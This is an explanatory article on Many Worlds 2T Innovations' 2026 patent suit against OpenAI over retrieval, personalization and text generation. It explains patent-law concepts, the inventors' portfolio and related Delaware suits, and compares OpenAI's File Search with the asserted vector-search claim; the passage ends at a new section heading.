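# Many Worlds v. OpenAI: the patent lawsuit over retrieval, personalization and text generation

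## The lawsuit and the patent law needed to follow it

Many Worlds v. OpenAI is a US patent lawsuit over how ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer tools search stored text, adapt to their users and choose words. Many Worlds 2T Innovations LLC filed it against OpenAI OpCo, LLC on August 31, 2026, in the Marshall Division of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI infringes five patents. It asks for a jury trial, royalties for past and continuing use, enhanced damages (an increase a judge may order for willful infringement) and an injunction (a court order to stop infringing).

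Nearly everything public about the complaint comes from one article in a trade publication, IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*. The article is detailed, but it paraphrases the complaint and does not quote the patents. It is therefore a better guide to what Many Worlds accuses OpenAI of doing than to whether the patents cover it.

The defendant, OpenAI OpCo, is one company within the OpenAI group. In a filing in its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described OpenAI OpCo as a Delaware company that began in 2018 as OpenAI L.P., took its present form in January 2023 and has its principal place of business in San Francisco. Many Worlds therefore has to justify suing it in Texas, and does so by pointing to a data-center campus in Denton County.

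### The five patents

All five patents name Steven Dennis Flinn and Naomi Felina Moneypenny as inventors. According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds says the inventions fix weaknesses in older recommendation systems. Those systems relied on collaborative filtering, which suggests to one user what similar users chose and pays little attention to the content of the items. Because this method depends on past choices, it fails for new users and for items nobody has chosen yet, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Many Worlds also alleges that the older systems could not explain their recommendations. It argues that its patents solved both problems by analyzing content as well as user behavior.

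Understanding the accusations requires only three technical terms. Retrieval means finding stored material relevant to a request, often so that a language model can use it in its answer. An embedding, also called a vector, is a list of numbers representing a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step.

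| Patent | Title | Issued | What Many Worlds accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,676,742 ('742) | Contextual Scope-Based Discovery Systems | March 18, 2014 | Indexes that organize embedded content by degree of relatedness, with settings for how much to return, used together with inferences from the user's past behavior |
| 8,843,433 ('433) | Integrated Search and Adaptive Discovery System and Method | September 23, 2014 | Recommendations built on retrieval, using relevance scores and interests inferred, topic by topic, from usage |
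| 10,699,202 ('202) | Inferential-based Communications Method and System | June 30, 2020 | Text generation that selects words using relevancy values for content, topic values drawn from the user's behavior, and rules of syntax |
| 12,299,603 ('603) | Vector-Based Search Method and System | May 13, 2025 | Search that embeds stored content and the user's query in the same space, compares them and returns the closest matches |
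| 12,307,388 ('388) | Probabilistically Tunable Conversational Method and System | May 20, 2025 | Text generation with user-adjustable controls over token selection, on a theme derived from the vector of a retrieved item |

IPWatchdog dates the '433 patent to September 23, 2024, which is a misprint. The patent-data site Patent Leaderboard's *Naomi Felina Moneypenny* gives September 23, 2014. That date fits the patent's number, because US patents are numbered consecutively and 8,843,433 falls between the numbers of patents dated March 2014 and June 2020. IPWatchdog also calls the '433 patent the second oldest of the five. Its dates for the other four patents match Patent Leaderboard's, and a second listing, Trea's *Naomi Felina Moneypenny*, has the same dates for the '202, '388 and '603 patents.

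The '742 accusation covers the most products: ChatGPT, its Memory, Shopping Research, Deep Research, Projects and Search features, and OpenAI's Vector Stores and File Search tools for developers. Many Worlds alleges that certain controls in these products match the patent's mechanism for setting the scope of a "contextual neighborhood", roughly the set of items that count as close to a starting point. These controls include relevance thresholds, limits on the number of results, and reranking, which reorders results after a first search.

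### Claims, limitations and infringement

A patent has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and must support the claims. The claims are numbered sentences at the end, and they alone define what the owner may stop others from doing. The title doesn't define the patent's scope, so Many Worlds' patent called Vector-Based Search Method and System covers only what its claims describe, which may be a good deal narrower than vector-based search.

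Each claim consists of limitations, or required elements, and a product infringes only if it meets every one of them. An invented claim shows how this works:

> A method comprising: (a) storing recipes on a server; (b) giving each recipe a number for how spicy it is; and (c) sending a user the recipe whose number is closest to a number the user typed in.

Suppose a cooking website stores recipes, scores each for spiciness and sends every visitor the most popular one. It meets (a) and (b) but not (c), so it does not literally infringe, even if the rest of the site closely resembles the patented method. A second website that does all three things and also translates the recipes into French does infringe, because "comprising" in a claim means "including at least".

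A third website is a harder case. Its visitors move a slider from "mild" to "hot", and the software turns the slider's position into a number. Nobody types anything, so on a strict reading the website doesn't meet limitation (c). The patent owner can still invoke the doctrine of equivalents, under which a substitute may satisfy a limitation if it differs only insubstantially from what the claim requires. Courts often ask whether the substitute performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, to reach the same result, and the slider may well meet that test.

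In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), the Supreme Court held that courts must apply the doctrine of equivalents to each limitation separately, so a patent owner cannot use it to eliminate one. The website that sends everybody the most popular recipe therefore still does not infringe. If the applicant added the words "typed in" during examination to get the Patent Office to grant the claim, the owner usually cannot use the doctrine to recover what it gave up.

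Under this rule, OpenAI can defeat an infringement allegation by showing that its product lacks one limitation of the claim. Many Worlds has to prove that the product meets every limitation, but it needs only one claim, in one patent, that OpenAI infringes and fails to invalidate. A patent may contain dozens of claims, and owners pick the ones that suit the accused product.

Press paraphrases therefore need careful reading. IPWatchdog, for example, reports that OpenAI's search compares vectors by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. This is part of Many Worlds' account of OpenAI's product, and it does not establish that the '603 claims require cosine similarity or that they require nothing else.

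Many Worlds alleges both direct and induced infringement of each patent. A company infringes directly when it makes, uses, sells or offers to sell the patented invention in the United States, or imports it, without permission. Direct infringement doesn't require bad intent or even knowledge of the patent. Inducement means encouraging someone else to infringe. It requires that the other party infringe, that the inducer know of the patent, and that it know the encouraged acts infringe.

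Pleading both direct and induced infringement makes sense for software that people use over a network. To directly infringe a method claim, one party must generally perform every step or be legally responsible for the steps that others perform. OpenAI's customers are at least partly responsible for some of the conduct in this complaint, such as when a developer sets a relevance threshold or adjusts the randomness of a model's output. If a customer infringes, Many Worlds would have to show that OpenAI induced the infringement, which includes proving what OpenAI knew and when. IPWatchdog mentions no warning letter before the suit, and courts have disagreed about whether a complaint can itself give a defendant the required knowledge.

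### How this differs from the copyright suits

OpenAI is also fighting lawsuits over the text it used to train its models. Six days before Many Worlds filed, *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library* (Esfandiari, 2026) reported that the how-to website wikiHow had sued under the Copyright Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Such suits have little in common legally with Many Worlds' patent suit in Marshall.

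Copyright protects the particular way an author expressed something, while a patent protects a way of doing something. Unlike a copyright plaintiff, a patent owner does not have to prove copying, so engineers who worked out the same method by themselves can still infringe.

Fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying, is central to the training cases. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings urging a New York court to accept it, as Esfandiari reported in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (2026). Patent law has no fair use defense, so a patent defendant argues instead that its product lacks a limitation, or that the patent is invalid because the invention was not new, was obvious, or was not the kind of thing that can be patented.

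Buying licenses for training data would not help OpenAI here either. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic*, makes this point about two suits filed in Delaware on November 12, 2026, over five other patents by Flinn and Moneypenny. A summary line in Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms the suit against Anthropic. Hetzscholdt credits the analysis to ChatGPT-6, a product of one of the defendants, so it needs some caution, but the legal point is sound. A model trained entirely on licensed text could still run a patented search method when it answers a question. Unless it wins or pays, OpenAI can escape a patent dispute only by changing the product until at least one limitation is clearly missing.

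Other patent owners have also sued AI companies. The University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in Delaware over neural network methods. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* presents the case as a shift from suits over copyrighted books to suits over model architecture. Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has sued Microsoft over a data-center chip, in the same Texas district where Many Worlds sued. Christian Hurt, a patent litigator in Dallas, expects "a wave of these AI and data center cases" and compares it to the litigation that followed the internet boom. But the figures in Robert's article, such as a 119% rise in federal patent disputes over one type of memory chip in 2025, concern hardware. They are weak evidence about suits like this one,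 where the patents cover software and face an eligibility challenge that chip patents seldom do.

### The stages of a case, and where this one stands

A federal patent case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. The defendant has 21 days to respond after the plaintiff formally delivers it. If the defendant agrees to waive formal delivery, it has 60 days from when the plaintiff requested the waiver. The parties often agree to more time. The response is either an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or a motion to dismiss.

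A defendant files a motion to dismiss to end all or part of a case before either side has gathered evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. OpenAI OpCo recently won at this stage against a company called MITII, which had sued over patents on turning text into video. MITII filed the suit in the Northern District of California on January 9, 2026, according to the docket listing in GreyB's *MITII, Inc. v. OpenAI Global, LLC*. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that by May 12 the court had granted OpenAI's motion, finding that the patents claimed an abstract idea and lacked an inventive concept.

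That ruling concerned different patents and does not bind a judge in Texas, but it makes a similar motion against Many Worlds an obvious choice for OpenAI. IPWatchdog considers a challenge under Section 101, which governs what kinds of invention can be patented, "virtually guaranteed". Many Worlds evidently expects one, because its complaint already argues that the patents are eligible. OpenAI could also contest the choice of court at this stage.

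If the case survives, both sides exchange documents and technical evidence. This exchange is often the first chance for a plaintiff suing over a commercial AI service to look at source code. The Eastern District's patent rules require the owner to identify where it finds each element of a claim in the accused product. Several of Many Worlds' allegations depend on what happens inside OpenAI's system when somebody changes a setting. OpenAI's public documentation shows which settings a developer can change but reveals much less about their internal effects.

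The next step is claim construction, in which the judge rules on what the disputed words of the claims mean. The Supreme Court gave this task to judges rather than juries in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), so lawyers call the hearing a Markman hearing. The judge looks for the meaning the words would have had to a skilled person in the field at the time of the invention, reading them alongside the specification and the record of the patent's examination. In the recipe example, the judge would decide whether a number that a user has "typed in" includes a number set with a slider. In this case, the parties are likely to dispute the meaning of "contextual neighborhood", if IPWatchdog's phrase reflects the claims. The term has no settled meaning among engineers who build language models, so the judge's definition could matter a great deal.

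A broad claim construction brings more products within a patent claim, but it also exposes the claim to more prior art, which is what was publicly known before the date that counts for the claim. Prior art can make the claim invalid. A narrow construction makes the claim harder to invalidate, but the claim may then no longer cover the defendant's product. The ruling often leads the parties to settle, or one of them to ask the judge to decide the case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute.

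At trial, the jury decides whether the defendant infringed, and usually whether the patents are valid and how much the defendant owes in damages. Many Worlds would have to show that infringement is more likely than not. OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, to invalidate a patent, because the law presumes that granted patents are valid. The loser can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from every district. That court generally decides the meaning of claims without deferring to the trial judge, and reading a single term differently can lead it to overturn a verdict.

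It is unclear how far Many Worlds' case has moved along this path. Web and news searches under the plaintiff's name, up to early December 2026, found no case number, judge, lawyers for either side, court order, copy of the complaint or statement from OpenAI about the suit. These searches do not cover the court's docket, so OpenAI may have responded there without any press coverage. Its response also may not be due yet. If Many Worlds requested a waiver on the day it filed, the response was due around the end of October. But a plaintiff has 90 days to deliver a complaint, and if Many Worlds used all of them, OpenAI has until late December, or longer with an extension.

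## The inventors, their patents and the company that sued

ManyWorlds, Inc., a Texas company, owned most of the patents that Steven Dennis Flinn and Naomi Felina Moneypenny obtained over two decades. The plaintiff is a company with nearly the same name, Many Worlds 2T Innovations LLC. IPWatchdog does not explain how the two companies are connected, and patent records show only part of the connection.

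### ManyWorlds, Inc. and the "learning layer"

GoodIP's *MANYWORLDS INC*, a page on a patent-data site, dates the company's first patent publication to 2001 and counts 43 applications, the latest from about 2009. ManyWorlds, Inc. began with ideas about running a business, and some of its applications have titles such as "Business lifecycle management system" and "Generative investment process". By 2006 most of the titles concern software that adapts to its users, including recommendation systems, location-aware systems and advertising on social networks. GoodIP lists Flinn and Moneypenny under two spellings each, and the counts for each inventor add up to 43, so the two probably share credit for every application.

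An adaptive recommender keeps revising its estimate of what a user wants. Suppose an engineer opens three reports on pump failures, saves one and forwards it to a colleague. The software treats each action as evidence of interest in pumps, perhaps giving more weight to saving and forwarding than to opening, and then looks for related reports. According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds' complaint says the patents use "fuzzy networks" for this. A fuzzy network gives each link between items a strength, such as 0.8, instead of recording only whether a link exists. The software can recommend the most strongly linked reports and adjust the strengths as people use or ignore those reports.

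Flinn described the business version of this idea in a 2010 book, *The Learning Layer*. The learning layer is software that runs on top of an organization's existing document stores and social tools, learns from what employees do there, and recommends documents and colleagues to them. ManyWorlds, Inc. sold software of this kind under the name Synxi, for workplace platforms such as Microsoft SharePoint. The company therefore did more than hold patents, at least in the early 2010s, though this does not mean that the plaintiff sells anything.

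The early applications also give some support to Many Worlds' allegation that older recommenders could not explain their suggestions. GoodIP lists a ManyWorlds, Inc. application called "Adaptive recommendation explanations", published in 2008, so the inventors were working on that problem long before ChatGPT. The listing does not show whether they were the first to solve it.

### Who owns the rest of the portfolio

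Patent Leaderboard's *Steven Dennis Flinn* credits Flinn with 87 patents. Its breakdown by owner adds up to 86:

| Listed owner | Patents | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ManyWorlds, Inc. | 53 | Recommendations, finding experts, search, text generation |
| Unknown | 11 | Probably mostly attention-based neural networks |
| Revealit | 8 | Identifying objects in video |
| World Assets Consulting | 8 | Adaptive systems, explanations of recommendations |
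| Uber | 5 | Matching people with one another |
| Gula Consulting | 1 | Writing messages with phrases chosen from recipients' behavior |

ManyWorlds, Inc. had evidently parted with some patents well before the suit against OpenAI. For example, World Assets Consulting holds a patent called "Adaptive recommendation explanations", the same title as the 2008 application. Trea lists that patent with a date of October 2015 and a number beginning with "RE", which means it is a reissue that replaces an earlier patent to correct it.

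Uber presumably bought its five patents, which suggests that it saw some value in the inventors' work. It pairs drivers with passengers, so it has an obvious interest in software for matching people. But a purchase is weak evidence that the patents would survive a challenge in court, because large companies also buy patents to keep them away from potential plaintiffs.

The Gula Consulting patent may matter more to OpenAI. Its title, "Computer-based communication generation using phrases selected based on behaviors of communication recipients", sounds similar to that of the '202 patent, one of the two text-generation patents in the Texas suit. The titles don't show whether the patents' claims overlap. If they do, a license from Many Worlds would not protect OpenAI from a suit by Gula Consulting.

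IPWatchdog mentions no earlier lawsuit or ruling on any of the five patents. Two of them, the '388 and '603 patents, were only about 15 months old when Many Worlds sued, which left little time for earlier litigation over them. If no court has interpreted the patents before, the judge in Marshall will be the first to decide what their disputed terms mean.

### How the five patents reached the plaintiff

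Trea lists ManyWorlds, Inc. as the owner of the '202, '388 and '603 patents. Sites like it often show a patent's owner at the time it was granted, and may miss later sales. If Trea does this, ManyWorlds, Inc. still owned the '388 patent when it was granted on May 20, 2025, and the plaintiff acquired its rights sometime before it sued on August 31, 2026.

The plaintiff's name suggests that the inventors, or ManyWorlds, Inc., set it up to hold these patents. But an outside buyer could have chosen the same name, and inventors who sell their patents sometimes keep a share of whatever the buyer collects. An investor might also be paying for the lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds (third-party litigation funding), but there is no evidence either way.

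The Patent Office's assignment records, in which owners register transfers, should show who transferred the five patents and when. RPX, a company that businesses pay to reduce their risk from patent suits, reports in *Q4 in Review* (2026) that the office resumed releasing these records to the public in late 2025. The records often don't show who owns the company that received the patents, and many states don't require a limited liability company like the plaintiff to publish a list of its owners. Congress has considered requiring more disclosure about litigation funders. RPX says that a litigation funding bill advanced from committee for the first time in late 2025, on a vote that split sharply along party lines over disclosure.

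Generally, only a party that owns a patent, or holds nearly all the rights in it, can sue alone for infringement. OpenAI will therefore want to see every transfer of the patents from the two inventors to the plaintiff, and a missing transfer could lead the judge to dismiss the claims on the affected patent.

### Is Many Worlds a non-practicing entity?

A non-practicing entity, or NPE, is a patent owner that does not make or sell products using its patents. The term covers very different organizations, usually including universities. RPX's *Monetization Firms, Familiar Individuals, and Inventor-Controlled Plaintiffs* includes firms whose business is making money from patents and a Texas company that sued over patents licensed from a Korean research institute. The University of Tennessee's licensing arm had never asserted its two widely cited patents before it sued Anthropic, according to Ritti's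 *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* (2026).

Many Worlds probably fits the definition. IPWatchdog mentions no Many Worlds product, and the company is seeking royalties, the usual form of damages for an owner that has lost no sales to the defendant. Companies that sell products also seek royalties, however, so this is not proof. If the plaintiff and ManyWorlds, Inc. have the same owners, the inventors would be enforcing patents on their own work after trying to sell products based on it.

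Critics use a harsher term, "patent troll", for firms that make money by threatening suits that cost more to fight than to settle. *patent trolls*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Mullin on the technology site Techdirt, gives the example of a patent owner whose companies are linked to more than 1,300 lawsuits. A critic quoted there says the method is to put a single weak patent in a new company, sue many businesses, and offer each a license for less than an initial defense would cost, usually around $50,000. Most defendants have good reason to pay even if they believe the patent is invalid, so its validity may never be tested.

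*Patent Trolls: Evidence from Targeted Firms* (2019), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers, also gives evidence of wider harm. It found that NPEs tend to sue companies with a lot of cash, even when the cash comes from a business unrelated to the patent, and that companies that settled or lost then cut back on research. These findings are averages across many suits, so they can't show whether a particular plaintiff has a good claim.

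The main argument for NPEs is that small inventors often can't enforce their patents alone. Taking a patent case to trial commonly costs millions of dollars, and a large company might ignore an inventor who can't afford that. A firm with money and legal expertise can buy the patent or fund the suit, which gives the inventor some return and makes the threat of enforcement credible. US patent law does not require a patent's owner to make anything, and many universities rely on this when they license their research.

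This argument depends on how much of the money reaches the inventors. A working paper by Li Guo and Yang Yu, listed in Charles River Associates' *IP Literature Watch August 2026* (2026), studies how buyers and sellers share the gains from patent sales. It uses US transactions from 1975 to 2012 and measures each side's gain by how its stock price reacted to news of the sale. That method works only for companies with traded shares, so it can't show how much two inventors gain when they transfer patents to a private company.

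Many Worlds doesn't closely resemble the nuisance plaintiffs that Masnick and Mullin describe. It is suing on five patents, which makes the case expensive, and its known target can easily afford to defend itself. It also wants an injunction. Many Worlds appears to be seeking much more than a quick payment, though none of this shows that its patents are valid or that OpenAI infringes them.

The trend in NPE litigation was mixed around the time of the suit. RPX found that filings by NPEs grew in 2025 for a second year in a row. But in the first quarter of 2026, NPEs added 495 defendants to their litigation campaigns, 18% fewer than the 604 they added a year earlier, according to RPX's *Q1 in Review* (2026).

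The label matters to OpenAI because a company sued by a competitor over patents can often respond by claiming that the competitor's products infringe the company's own patents. This threat encourages both sides to settle, and it is one reason technology companies collect patents they never plan to enforce. It doesn't work against a plaintiff with no products, so if Many Worlds sells nothing, OpenAI's patents will be of little use in Marshall. OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024) describes the pledge as a sign that OpenAI expected suits from patent-assertion entities, firms that specialize in enforcing patents, as well as from competitors.

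### The second front in Delaware

The two Delaware suits over the inventors' other patents were filed ten weeks after the Texas suit. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiff is Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies LLC, which asserts the same five patents against OpenAI and Anthropic. Law360 describes the company suing Anthropic as a Texas technology company and the patents as covering AI attention. Hetzscholdt's machine-written page is the only source for the suit against OpenAI, so the details of that suit need checking against the complaint.

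Attention is a technique a neural network uses to calculate how much weight to give each part of its input. In the sentence "The cup fell off the table because it wobbled", attention can help a model connect "it" with "table". Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, use attention throughout.

The Delaware accusations cover much more fundamental parts of the technology than the Texas ones. Many Worlds targets how OpenAI's products search, personalize and choose words. According to Hetzscholdt, Flinn's company also targets how the models are built and trained, and how they reason, write code, use tools and process images. OpenAI might be able to change a search feature to avoid infringing, but replacing the attention mechanism throughout its models would be far harder.

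The patents asserted in Delaware appear to belong to a family that grew very quickly. Patent Leaderboard lists 12 patents called "Iterative attention-based neural network training and processing", all issued between February and August 2025. Hetzscholdt reports that the five asserted patents also date from 2025 and contain 1,080 claims, an average of 216 each. The Patent Office's basic filing fee covers only 20 claims. Having more claims gives the owner more ways to describe an accused product, but also gives the defendants more to challenge.

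Flinn and Moneypenny (2025), *Iterative attention-based neural network training and processing*, contains an example of such a claim. It is one of the 12 patents, though it may not be among the five in court. Its first claim requires a trained network that uses attention to turn a record of user behavior into vectors. The system identifies vectors that represent the user's preferences, compares them with vectors for items of content, and sends the user a message based on the best matches. Despite the patent's title, the claim describes a recommender that uses an attention network. A chatbot that answers a single question without considering the user's preferences or searching stored content would probably not infringe that claim, but the patent has 99 other claims.

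The timing will also be disputed. Flinn and Moneypenny filed that application in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, but traced it through a series of earlier applications to January 2016 and August 2015. The law allows this if the earlier documents describe what the new claims cover. Those dates fall after Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues published a well-known attention method for machine translation in 2014, but before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. The defendants can therefore argue that attention was not new, and that the inventors' early documents do not describe the later systems the claims are supposed to cover.

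Ownership of the attention patents is easier to trace than that of the five patents in Texas. A published application, Flinn and Moneypenny (2024), *Iterative Attention-based Neural Network Training and Processing*, lists ManyWorlds, Inc. as owner. Flinn owned the 2025 patent when it was issued, and a company bearing Flinn's name is now suing over patents that seem to come from the same family. ManyWorlds, Inc. may have divided its portfolio between separate companies for enforcement, with Many Worlds 2T receiving the older recommendation and search patents. That would fit the names and dates but is unconfirmed.

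The two cases overlap most in memory and retrieval. Both plaintiffs claim that OpenAI infringes their patents with features that store information about a user or search for material to include in an answer. OpenAI could pay one plaintiff for a license and still have to defend the same features against the other, unless the same people control both plaintiffs and agree to settle both cases together.

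## Does OpenAI's retrieval infringe? The three search and personalization patents

Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's search and personalization features infringe three patents. Its case looks strongest on the '603 patent, because ordinary vector search appears to do nearly everything that patent requires. The '742 and '433 patents also involve learning from a user's past behavior, which OpenAI's search tool for developers does not appear to do by itself.

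### The problem the patents address

Suppose Ana and Ben liked the same four novels, and Ana also liked a fifth. Collaborative filtering recommends the fifth novel to Ben without using any information about the novels themselves. In an older dispute over search patents, the defendants wrote that both sides agreed collaborative filtering requires "feedback from other users with similar interests or needs", according to a brief collected in Justia's *I/P Engine, Inc. v. AOL, Inc. et al*.

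Because of the cold-start problem, the software can't recommend a sixth novel that came out today. It also can't show Ben that the fifth novel, like three of his favorites, is a sea story with an unreliable narrator. IPWatchdog reports that Many Worlds calls such systems a "black box" for this reason.

Software that analyzes the novels' text can recommend the new one immediately and point to what it has in common with the others. The inventors still compared users in a related patent that Many Worlds is not asserting, *Serendipitous recommendations system and method* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2014). It describes a recommender that looks for contrasts between one person's interests and other people's. Users can adjust how surprising its suggestions are, and the recommender can generate explanations.

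OpenAI's file search never had this kind of cold-start problem, because it doesn't rely on other people's choices. That alone is not a defense, since a product can infringe even if it solves a different problem from the one the inventors had in mind. But if the specification is mostly about systems that learn from their users, OpenAI has a better argument that the claims don't cover a search engine that doesn't.

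### Fuzzy networks, affinities and neighborhoods

*Contextual Scope-Based Discovery Systems* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2012), the application that became the '742 patent, defines a fuzzy network as a set of nodes with "relationships among the nodes that have affinities that are by degree". A node can be any kind of information in a computer. A company's organization chart is a non-fuzzy network, because one employee either reports to another or does not.

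Other researchers have used similar language. Rocha, Simas and colleagues generated recommendations for a library web service at Los Alamos National Laboratory using what they called fuzzy graphs, with links weighted based on how often things occurred together. But inventors may define their own terms, and courts generally hold them to those definitions, so the wording in the application should matter more than ordinary usage.

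An affinity is the strength of a relationship, which can be between two documents or between a document and a person. The application describes an "affinity vector", which lists one user's affinities for several objects. An engineer's vector might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) for a pump report, a payroll guide and a valve manual. The system infers these values from the engineer's behavior. Another related patent, *Multi-social network discovery system and method* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2014), describes a system that generates affinity values from activity on several social networks that the user selects.

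An affinity vector and an embedding are both lists of numbers, but each number in the engineer's affinity vector concerns one identifiable document, while the numbers in an embedding usually mean nothing individually. The embedding as a whole represents what a piece of text is about, so an embedding of the pump report would be the same even if nobody had ever opened it.

A contextual neighborhood is a part of the network that the system treats as relevant in a given situation, which can depend on an object the user has selected. When the engineer opens the pump report, the neighborhood might contain every document linked to it with an affinity of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would widen the neighborhood. The abstract in RPX's *Contextually integrated learning layer*, which concerns another ManyWorlds patent outside the suit, describes a neighborhood that depends on where the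 user has navigated and on a scope the user sets.

### How OpenAI searches stored files

OpenAI sells developers a tool called File Search, which searches collections of files called vector stores. The steps below come from OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, and some default settings may have changed since.

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer wants a chatbot that answers repair questions, and its developer uploads 300 manuals. OpenAI's software splits each manual into chunks. By default, each chunk is 800 tokens long and overlaps the next by 400, so a sentence near the end of one chunk also appears in the next, along with the text that follows it. A neural network then turns each chunk into an embedding of 256 numbers, and OpenAI stores the embeddings and the text.

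When a customer asks why the chain slips, the system may first rewrite the question to suit a search, or split a complicated question into several searches. It then embeds the query and looks for chunks with similar embeddings, whereas a keyword search looks for matching words. Syed and Russi's *What is vector search?*, written for IBM, explains that a vector search finds the stored items nearest to the query by some measure of distance. It can therefore find a passage about a worn cassette even if the passage never uses the word "slip".

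Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers in two vectors, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the query be (0.6, 0.8). Its length is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1. The three documents below also have length 1, so dividing by the lengths doesn't change the result.

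| Document | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.7 keeps documents A and C and drops B. A limit of one result keeps only A.

Vector search is weak at finding exact strings, such as a part number, so File Search also runs a keyword search, a combination called hybrid search. Elastic's *What is vector search?* describes a common way to merge the results, reciprocal rank fusion, which uses each item's position in the two lists and ignores its raw scores. An item's combined score is usually the sum of 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears in. A chunk that comes first in the vector search but doesn't appear in the keyword results scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A chunk that comes second in both scores 2/62, or about 0.032, so it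 ranks higher. OpenAI's developer reference lists weights for this kind of fusion, which let a developer favor one type of search over the other.

File Search then reranks the candidates by scoring them again for relevance to the question. Developers can set a maximum number of results and a minimum score between 0 and 1. The minimum applies to the reranker's score, so a minimum of 0.7 doesn't necessarily require a cosine similarity of 0.7. The language model uses the remaining chunks to write an answer. Developers can also search a vector store directly and receive the chunks instead of an answer.

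### How ChatGPT uses a person's past behavior

File Search does not by itself build a profile of the people asking questions. If two customers of the bicycle company send the same query, they should get the same chunks unless the developer has written extra code to treat them differently.

ChatGPT's memory is a separate feature. It stores short notes, which OpenAI calls saved memories, such as "is training for a marathon", either at the user's request or automatically when a detail seems useful. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on earlier conversations that the user never asked it to remember. Users can turn off both saved memories and the use of earlier conversations.

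OpenAI has published little about how ChatGPT decides what to take from old conversations. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print a summary of the information it had stored about him. The summary included notable topics from past conversations and a breakdown of recent messages by category. Text extracted this way can contain errors, and OpenAI may have changed the system since, but the summary suggests ChatGPT had more than a list of notes.

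Memory can also affect searches. OpenAI's help pages gave the example of someone who is vegan, lives in San Francisco and asks for nearby restaurants. ChatGPT can add both facts to the query it sends to a search engine. Shopping Research, which OpenAI introduced in November 2025, can use ChatGPT's memory to suggest products, and it changes its suggestions when the user rejects a product or asks for more like it.

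### The '603 patent: searching by vector

A complaint usually matches a product to a claim one element at a time, so IPWatchdog's summary probably follows the structure of the '603 claim that Many Worlds asserts. If so, the claim has about five elements.

| Likely limitation | OpenAI feature | OpenAI's possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use neural networks to embed stored content objects in a multi-dimensional space | Embedding of chunks after upload | A chunk is only part of an object |
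| Embed the user's query in the same space | Embedding of the search query | The query may be OpenAI's rewritten version |
| Compare the query with the stored vectors by cosine similarity | Semantic part of File Search | The search may skip many stored vectors |
| Select the highest-scoring vectors | List of candidates | Keywords and reranking also affect the selection |
| Return the corresponding content | Chunks sent to the model or the developer | ChatGPT users see an answer, not the chunks |

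The objection about chunks is weak. In the 2012 application, Flinn and Moneypenny let an "object" be or contain almost any item of information, including text. If the '603 patent uses the word the same way, Many Worlds can argue that each chunk is an object. It can answer the objection about what users see by pointing to the direct search tool, which returns the chunks' text to the developer.

Rewriting the query could matter more. Suppose a customer types "chain keeps skipping" and OpenAI embeds "causes of bicycle chain slipping under load". If the claim requires embedding what the user entered, OpenAI can argue that it embedded something else. Many Worlds would probably answer that the rewritten query still expresses the user's request. It could also rely on direct searches, where the developer can leave rewriting off.

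Comparing a query with every stored vector takes too long, so large search systems often use an index to find a promising region and compare the query only with the vectors there. This approximate search sometimes misses the best match. OpenAI could argue that comparing a query "against the stored vectors" means comparing it with all of them, which approximate search doesn't do. Many Worlds would reply that comparing the query with thousands of stored vectors is enough, and that a claim rarely requires every item unless it says so.

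The most interesting objection OpenAI can raise is that its system returns the content with the best combined and reranked score, rather than the content with the highest-scoring vector. In the fusion example, the chunk with the closest vector ranked below one that did reasonably well in both searches. Many Worlds can answer that if the claim uses the word "comprising", adding keyword search and reranking doesn't avoid infringement, provided that the system still performs the claimed selection at some point. It can also answer that the closest chunk will often rank first anyway. In *Bell Communications Research v. Vitalink* (1995), the Federal Circuit held that a product that performs a patented method only some of the time still infringes.

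Many Worlds therefore has a good infringement argument on the '603 patent, unless the asserted claim contains a limitation missing from IPWatchdog's summary. The claim may match so closely because the applicant wrote it with OpenAI's product in mind. According to Trea's listing, the Patent Office published the '603 application on October 31, 2024, about a year after OpenAI first offered developers a retrieval tool. Applicants may write new claims this way as long as their original specification supports them. But the more closely the claim describes ordinary vector search, the more it risks covering older vector search too, which would make it invalid.

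### The '742 patent: is a vector index a network?

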